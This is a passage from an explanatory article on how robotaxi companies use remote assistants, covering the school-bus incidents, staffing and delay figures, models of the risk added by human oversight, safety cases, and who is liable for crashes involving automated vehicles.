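| Fleet monitoring | The car; staff look out for cars in trouble and send help | The car |

A remote assistant only advises, but can still in effect make the decision. This happens, for example, when a car requests confirmation that a road is open and drives on because the assistant said yes.

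Some staff do more than one of these jobs. At Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the same people monitor the fleet and answer requests. Waymo says its assistants work from a common pool instead of watching particular cars. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and then return to the pool.

### One request, step by step

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Their replies are the most detailed public account of this work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compares its assistants to dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Motional's reply describes how a typical request unfolds:

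1. The car comes across unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area and stops.
2. It sends the staff centre information about the scene and a plan for getting through.
3. A person looks at the view from the outside cameras, then approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage.
4. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves, and stays put if something is in the way.

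If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's cars also request help when they could continue without it, and they keep driving while they wait if they can. According to Waymo's reply, the car resolves most of its requests before a person answers. It can also delay or reject a suggestion. In one of the company's videos, a car waits to take a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it.

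All seven companies refused to reveal how often their cars get help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

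### What the companies have disclosed

Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines became widely known when its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed it under questioning by Markey at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The table combines the companies' replies with figures they later gave Markey's office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant.

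| Company | Where the staff work | One-way delay | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back to it | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
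| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the assistants were in the Philippines. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and deals with the police.

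Remote assistants at Waymo must pass a test for each type of request before answering it, and they requalify every six months. Those who make a mistake lose their certification until they have retrained. The inspection company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry guideline. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts.

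Tesla and Waymo disagree about remote driving. Tesla's staff first try advice and short nudges forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they may take direct control of a stationary car to move it out of a bad position, which saves waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, because remote driving is much more sensitive to delay. Its staff do have a tool to prompt a car stopped in a fast lane to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, they had not used it outside training.

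Waymo's tool comes close to remote driving, since a person chooses when the car moves and in which direction. Tesla's staff can move cars remotely at five times the speed, and Tesla withheld both the delay in its system and how often staff do this.

### What a delay costs

At 10 m/s (36 km/h), a car travels 2.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. Remote driving involves this delay twice, because the picture reaches the driver late and the driver's command reaches the car late. If the driver also takes a second to react, the car travels 15 metres after a hazard appears before the brakes respond. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's speed limit helps, because a car at 10 mph travels only 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds.

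The scene around a stopped car keeps changing while the car waits for advice. If a person takes five seconds to answer, a child walking at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 metres. Moving Waymo's overseas jobs to the United States would shorten the signal's round trip by about a fifth of a second, so the time people take to look and think matters far more. Wherever the person is, the car has to check the scene again before it acts.

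The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation. This would be true if cars relied on remote assistants to avoid collisions, but the companies say their cars do not. Nobody has established how long a delay would make remote assistance unsafe.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs one 30-second answer an hour. (The real figure is secret.) The average number of busy assistants is then

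3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25

If the cars run into trouble independently, the number will rarely exceed 40, so 70 people on duty would be plenty.

A tenfold surge in questions would keep 250 people busy, but 70 people can give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or one per car every 21 minutes. Each car would drive for 6 minutes, then wait about 15 for an answer. Keeping 250 people on duty all the time would prevent these waits, but on an ordinary day nine out of ten would have nothing to do.

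### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

The first traffic lights failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours, according to an account filed with the CPUC, which regulates robotaxi services in California. At about 5 p.m., requests for help began to far exceed their usual number and the remote assistants took longer to respond, so the cars waited longer at junctions they were designed to cross by themselves.

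Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution when a single car meets a broken traffic light, but the blackout prompted many cars to ask at once. A car that loses its connection falls back on finding a place to pull over. That fallback doesn't necessarily help when the connection still works but the answer is late.

More staff would have shortened the wait, and letting one answer apply to every car in the affected area might have too. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. This limits new requests but does little to help a car already stopped at a junction.

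### Waymo's cars and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for these buses and then drove on too early.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | New software reaches most of Waymo's fleet |
| 22 September | A car in Atlanta drives around the front of a stopped bus |
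| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a fix |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to keep away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Cars pass two more buses in Austin |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

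According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software is designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The September software predicted other road users' behaviour differently, and as a result it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and moved it on. This was an error of priorities, like giving too little weight to a row of cones. The fix gave staying still for a school bus priority over getting out of its way.

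But the Austin district counted five more incidents of cars passing buses in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Carrier Management (2025). In one of them, a student was still in the road. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. That cannot explain an incident on 1 December, which the district cited as evidence that the changes had not worked, according to a Reuters story in the AI Incident Database.

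The district also helped Waymo test its software. A school official quoted in a document published by the Oregon Legislature said he had provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo had brought two cars for four hours. "Another two or three violations" followed. Parked buses are useful for testing whether a car recognises the lights and the stop arm, but less useful for testing the fault Waymo had identified, which was misjudging what a bus in traffic is about to do.

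By January, Austin's school district knew of 20 incidents in which Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones, but it refused to stop driving near Austin's schools at the times the district specified.

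In a statement on 23 January, quoted by Education Week (2026), Peña said that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses a week, that none of the events had involved a collision, and that Waymo was confident its cars did better than human drivers. The last claim may be true, as many people also pass stopped buses. Checking it would require comparing the share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers pass, leaving out encounters with moving buses.

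The new query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without getting a citation, as happened in the first incident in Waymo's chronology.

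### When the person gives the wrong answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane between them. Investigators found that the incident involved a remote assistant.

A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

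The car had been behaving correctly until it received the person's answer. Companies that add a person to the system usually assume that the person's answer will be at least as safe as the machine's own choice, but here it was less safe.

The car's final check did not prevent the mistake either. Such a check works well when a suggestion conflicts with something the car can detect, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. But this car requested help with the signals because it could not interpret them reliably, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A check for obstacles may also have found nothing in the way, as in the closed freeway lanes. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice, and the incident does show that this assurance can't cover every kind of advice.

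A car can still weigh an answer against its own evidence. Suppose its software puts the probability that the signals are active at 90 percent, and assistants answer this question correctly 98 percent of the time. If the assistant says no, the probability that the signals are active after all is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16

or about one in six, which is far too high to drive past children. A mistaken "yes" would cost only a short wait, so it would be reasonable to ask a second person to confirm every "no". This would help less if a poor picture had misled the first person, because the second would see the same picture.

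The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office suggests that the assistant possibly had no US driving licence or that the picture possibly arrived late. Neither explanation fits well, because Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines and its American centres have the shorter delay. Waymo measures its assistants by speed as well as correctness, which could encourage hasty answers, but there is no evidence that this happened here. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

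The incident also makes Waymo's recall harder to judge. The November fix concerned cars that moved off because their software had classified them as being in the way. Even if that fix worked perfectly, this car would still have passed the bus, because a person had told it that the signals were off. A month earlier, on 3 December, NHTSA had asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what part remote assistance plays when a car decides whether to pass a stopped school bus.

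### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Companies decide for themselves how much delay is acceptable, how many cars one person may support and what training that person needs. The guideline TÜV SÜD used in its audit is voluntary and comes from an industry consortium.

Some binding rules apply to particular places or companies. California's vehicle agency sets training requirements for remote staff, which Zoox says it meets. Nuro says the agency reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox also has a federal exemption for its robotaxis, which expressly allows remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

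Senator Edward J. Markey has called on NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a law with "strict guardrails" for remote operators, according to a statement from his office. His report argues that assistants should generally hold a US driving licence. That rule would be easy to enforce, but it would not have prevented the mistake in Michigan if the assistant there already had a licence, as Waymo's account of its staffing suggests. Companies could instead be required to report how often staff give wrong answers, as happened in Austin, and how long cars wait during a surge, as happened in San Francisco.

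### Emergencies and sleeping passengers

Remote staff also help after collisions. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the car braked and stopped in its lane. An assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries. In the Cruise collision of 2023, by contrast, the car set off again before anyone could look at the scene.

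A more common problem is passengers falling asleep. They are allowed to sleep, but someone who doesn't respond may look ill from a distance. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep while riding home from a birthday party late at night. He woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

Calling emergency services is the cautious choice for any one passenger, but each false alarm occupies a crew that someone else may need. Seeing and speaking to passengers would help staff distinguish real emergencies from false alarms. Tesla's assistants can talk with riders who ask for help. Motional's path-planning assistants have no access to the cameras or microphones inside the car. This protects passengers' privacy but prevents the assistants from checking whether someone is asleep.

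## When a human makes the combination safer, and who is responsible

The Waymo car in Austin was correctly waiting for a school bus until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A supervising driver who brakes for a vehicle the car has missed makes it safer. Whether a person makes an automated car safer overall depends on how often they correct its mistakes and how often they cause new ones.

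### Failures caught and failures caused

A simple model counts the machine failures that the person misses, plus the harmful interventions that the person makes when the machine was right:

risk with a human = f × (1 − c) + h

Here f is how often the machine fails, c is the share of failures the person catches, and h is how often the person intervenes harmfully. Without a person the risk is f, so adding one reduces the risk only if c × f is greater than h. The table uses invented values, all per million miles.

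| Machine failures | Share caught | Failures missed | Harmful interventions | Total with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The first machine fails once every 10,000 miles. The person corrects 99 of every 100 failures, so the one harmful intervention they make every two million miles hardly matters. The second machine fails once every million miles, and its supervisor causes as many failures as they prevent. In the last row, the person makes the car more than five times as dangerous.

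For the case in the last row, it would help more to limit what the person can do, for example by providing a stop button instead of a steering wheel, than to make them more attentive. Even someone who caught every failure would still intervene harmfully five times as often as the machine fails.

The model gives all mistakes equal weight. If harmful interventions did a tenth as much harm as missed failures, the person in the second row would cut the total harm by almost half.

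It also treats c as a fixed number, although people and machines often miss the same things. Suppose half of the second machine's failures happen by day, when the driver catches 90 percent, and half at night, when the driver catches 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, as in the table. If an update then removes all the daytime failures, the machine fails half as often, but uncorrected failures fall only from 0.5 to 0.45 per million miles, because the driver was already catching most of the failures that the update removed.

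The three quantities can also affect one another. Drivers tend to catch a smaller share of failures when failures are rare. A company that relies on a person may also weaken the machine's own protections, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

Companies can count crashes, but estimating f and c requires knowing what the car would have done if the person had not intervened. Replaying each takeover in closed-loop simulation can give an estimate, as long as the simulated traffic reacts realistically.

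### Whether to keep an override

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which applies in most of Europe, requires drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. A 2016 amendment accepted automated systems that the driver can override or switch off. Since 2022 the convention has also allowed automated systems to take the driver's place where national law provides for it.

People who want to keep an override argue that software will fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and that someone on the spot may have information the software lacks, such as that a road is flooded. They also think passengers should have a say over a machine carrying them. Their best argument is that nobody knows the failure rate f exactly. If testers estimate one failure per million miles and the real figure is one per 10,000, an override that looked useless could prevent many crashes.

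According to a February 2016 reply from NHTSA, Google told the agency that passengers in the car it was developing without driver controls might make it less safe if they could try to override its decisions. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that applying rules written for human drivers to such cars "does nothing to enhance safety". It adds that these rules could hold back technology that might prevent some of the 35,000 to 40,000 deaths a year on American roads.

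The disagreement is partly about who would use the override. A robotaxi passenger may be asleep, drunk or unable to drive, so a passenger with a steering wheel would probably correct few failures and could cause some. This is a good reason to remove the wheel from a robotaxi, but a weaker reason to remove every means of stopping the car. It doesn't justify removing the wheel from a car whose owner is supposed to take over.

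### Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab

American safety standards assume that a car has a human driver. In July 2026, NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which has no manual controls, from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, rear visibility and windscreen wipers (NHTSA, 2026). The exemption runs until 31 July 2028, and NHTSA based it on a finding that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

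People can still intervene, but from outside the car. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes conditions that require trained remote assistants to be available at all times and bar the cars from driving in adverse weather. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent safety risk. Such an order would have its own dangers, because hundreds of cars stopping at once could block junctions and emergency vehicles.

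Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without an exemption from federal safety standards, having certified that the car meets all those that apply. Manufacturers in the United States normally certify their own vehicles, but the Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It is examining how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car.

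One of the federal safety standards requires a foot control for the brakes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, asking among other things whether the company had used temporary controls to certify the Cybercab. Tesla answered but marked the entire file confidential, so the public does not know Tesla's argument.

*Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Tesla with Zoox, which asked for permission. However, Zoox had also certified its own vehicle at first. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox maintained that it had done so in good faith, but acknowledged the agency's position that the standards require certain hand and foot controls.

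The rule about the brake pedal may soon disappear. NHTSA has started work on eight changes to its standards, but the existing ones stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Tesla could therefore be breaking a rule that serves little purpose in its car. But complying with it would not show that the software brakes for pedestrians. NHTSA has only begun to develop standards for how well automated systems drive, and its administrator expects the first by the end of the Trump administration, according to Aletihad (2026).

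### What the newest crash figures compare

Waymo has the most driverless miles, and two sets of figures compare its cars with human drivers. Waymo publishes one, based on crash reports it must file with NHTSA. The other comes from *Rise of the machines*, for which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) at IIHS read the descriptions of individual crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Rates are per million miles.

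| Figures from | Miles and period | Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo | The same | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | The same | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Any crash worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

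Waymo's human baseline comes from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. For the injury figure, Waymo also adjusts for the 32 percent of human injury crashes that go unreported. The most striking result is for serious injuries, with about three crashes compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

IIHS's result is useful because the researchers do not work for Waymo and used a different method. With 64 Waymo crashes in the comparison, the true reduction probably lies between 60 and 75 percent. Results for single cities are less certain. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than human drivers', but that was based on two crashes. Waymo reports 86 percent fewer crashes that injured a cyclist, while Teoh and colleagues found no clear difference. However, they had only three such crashes, and Waymo's figures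 cover more than five times the distance.

Empty cars make part of the injury comparison unfair. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81 percent of those caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent of crashes with someone aboard. Waymo points out that its airbag figures show a similar reduction, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Empty seats therefore probably don't explain most of the difference.

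Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its figures combine many software versions, so they don't show how safe the latest one is.

The human baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it is a lower standard than a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than humans does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

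### Why supervised and driverless figures differ

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Electrek. Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features had one every 2.2 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). The advantage is therefore eightfold over the average driver, but 2.4 times over people driving these Teslas, which are newer and better equipped than the average car.

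Part of the remaining difference may come from how Tesla counts crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a review of an earlier release, Koopman noted that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Some severe crashes also destroy the equipment that would have reported them. Thai (2026) reports that Tesla, again using its own data, claims 5.2 times fewer collisions than with manual driving over 65 million kilometres in Europe.

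Even perfect counting would not make these figures comparable with Waymo's. In the model's terms, a supervised fleet's crash rate is f × (1 − c) + h. If h is zero, a rate of one crash per 5 million miles could come from software that fails once in 50,000 miles with a driver who catches 99 percent of the failures, or from software that fails once in 5 million miles with a driver who catches none. Without the driver, the first car would crash a hundred times as often, while the second car's crash rate would not change.

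A driverless fleet's crash rate is closer to f, but remote assistants still affect it. They may prevent some crashes and cause some violations, as they did in Austin.

FSD and robotaxis also drive different kinds of miles. Drivers can switch FSD off before a difficult junction, whereas a robotaxi has to get through the junction or plan a route that avoids it.

Tesla's robotaxis show how uncertain the step from supervised to driverless is. They had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one per 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune compares this with one minor collision per 229,000 miles for the average driver. The comparison is rough, because robotaxi companies must report very small bumps that drivers often do not report. Tesla employees were also on board for most of that period, so the figures do not measure the software alone.

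### One argument from many kinds of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks one large claim into smaller ones and backs each with evidence. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, and uses its crash figures as a check afterward.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor must address. It has no numerical pass mark. Developers must deal with a long list of hazards, define measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are on the road, and have the safety case independently assessed. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the parts of road vehicles that use AI, including how training data is chosen and how learned models are tested and then monitored after release.

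Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 lane closures a year, and the company claims its cars will wrongly enter no more than 15 of them.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The planner stays out of closed lanes | Stress tests in simulation, repeated on a track | Fails at 1 closure in 100 |
| The runtime monitor catches those failures | Tests in which engineers make the planner fail | Catches 90% |
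| Remote assistants confirm the closure after an alarm | Timed trials with working staff, including a surge in requests | Wrong 2% of the time |

The planner would fail 100 times a year. The monitor would miss 10 of these failures and raise alarms for the other 90, and assistants would wrongly let the car proceed after about 2 of those alarms. In total, about 12 failures a year would go uncorrected, so the claim holds.

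This calculation combines tests, monitoring and human performance, but it is valid only if each result still holds for the cases that the earlier step passes on. If the monitor uses the same cameras as the planner, it may catch only half of the planner's real failures, and the total would then be 51. Road records can reveal such a mistake. If cars entered eight closed lanes in 37 days, as Waymo's did in the autumn of 2026, a company making this claim would have to withdraw it and find the false assumption.

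Explanations can be evidence in a safety case, but the claims they support depend on how the engineers tested them. The Concept-Wrapper Network's low score for "close to cyclist" is evidence against a claim that the planner responds to cyclists, because the planner can use only the network's scores. A driving model's written statement that it is braking for a cyclist does not support a claim that the model responds to cyclists until someone has shown that the text affects the path. A company can claim that an explanation helps a supervising driver only if experiments show that drivers correct more of the car's mistakes when they see the explanation.

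According to Baker Donelson, a draft US House bill of May 2026 would require safety cases for automated commercial vehicles, and manufacturers would have to show that such a vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. But a company writes its own safety case and has an interest in the conclusion. Independent assessors can look for gaps only if they see the evidence, and the public sees very little of it.

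### Control without a steering wheel

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines control in a way that doesn't require anyone to hold the steering wheel. The definition, developed partly in response to the debate about autonomous weapons, has two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Waymo's cars failed this condition when they drove past school buses to avoid being in the way. Everyone involved cared more about the children than about the delay, but the cars' behaviour did not reflect that.

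Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or operates the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An engineer who approves the planner's release knowing how often it misses lane closures could meet this condition, but a car owner who has never heard of the problem could not.

A driver at the wheel is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control, so even a car without a steering wheel can qualify. One weakness of the definition is that people's reasons can conflict, for instance when a passenger is in a hurry and a pedestrian wants more room, and tracking alone does not settle whose reasons should count. Another is that a company could appear to satisfy tracing by naming a responsible manager who has no power to delay a release.

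In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes what can go wrong without such control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The case only partly fits Elish's description. The operator had no influence over the software's delayed braking or the decision to have her work alone, but she could have watched the road. A clearer case would be a court blaming a driver for a silent failure at Level 3.

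### Who answers for a crash

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does the most to prevent that outcome. It requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter comparison than the average driver in Waymo's figures. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if the person fails to take over within the time allowed after a transition demand. Cars without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator.

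Under a 2018 law, if a self-driving car injures someone, its insurer pays first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore does not have to prove a defect in a neural network. Drivers of Level 2 cars get no immunity, and the 2024 Act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could make people think it drives itself. The government has brought forward permits for pilot taxi services to 2026 and plans to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

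UN rules deal mainly with approval. Regulation 157 already covers Level 3 driving on motorways. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a broader draft global regulation for automated driving systems and submitted it for a vote scheduled for June. Under the draft, manufacturers must have a safety management system and a safety case, and must keep monitoring and reporting on their vehicles after approval. National law still determines who pays after a crash and whom a court can punish.

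The United States has no general federal law on who is responsible, so state law and juries largely decide. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her companion. The driver had bent down to look for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury held him 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

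The verdict shows that a carmaker can be liable even when the driver was supposed to be supervising, but carmakers are not always found liable. In 2023, a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash in which the plaintiffs blamed Autopilot. The outcome of such cases depends on their facts, including what the company told its customers. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a CNBC report cited by Senator Markey's office.

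A driverless American robotaxi has nobody in the car to share the blame. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. It is less clear what would happen to a remote assistant whose wrong answer led to a death. A court would have to decide how much the assistant could see and whether the company had pressed the assistant to answer quickly.

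Courts need evidence to make such decisions, and the company usually holds it. In the Benavides case, Koopman writes, Tesla claimed not to have a crash report that the car had sent. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal investigators a false report about the San Francisco collision, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The British Act makes it a crime for a responsible company to withhold safety information or to give false safety information.
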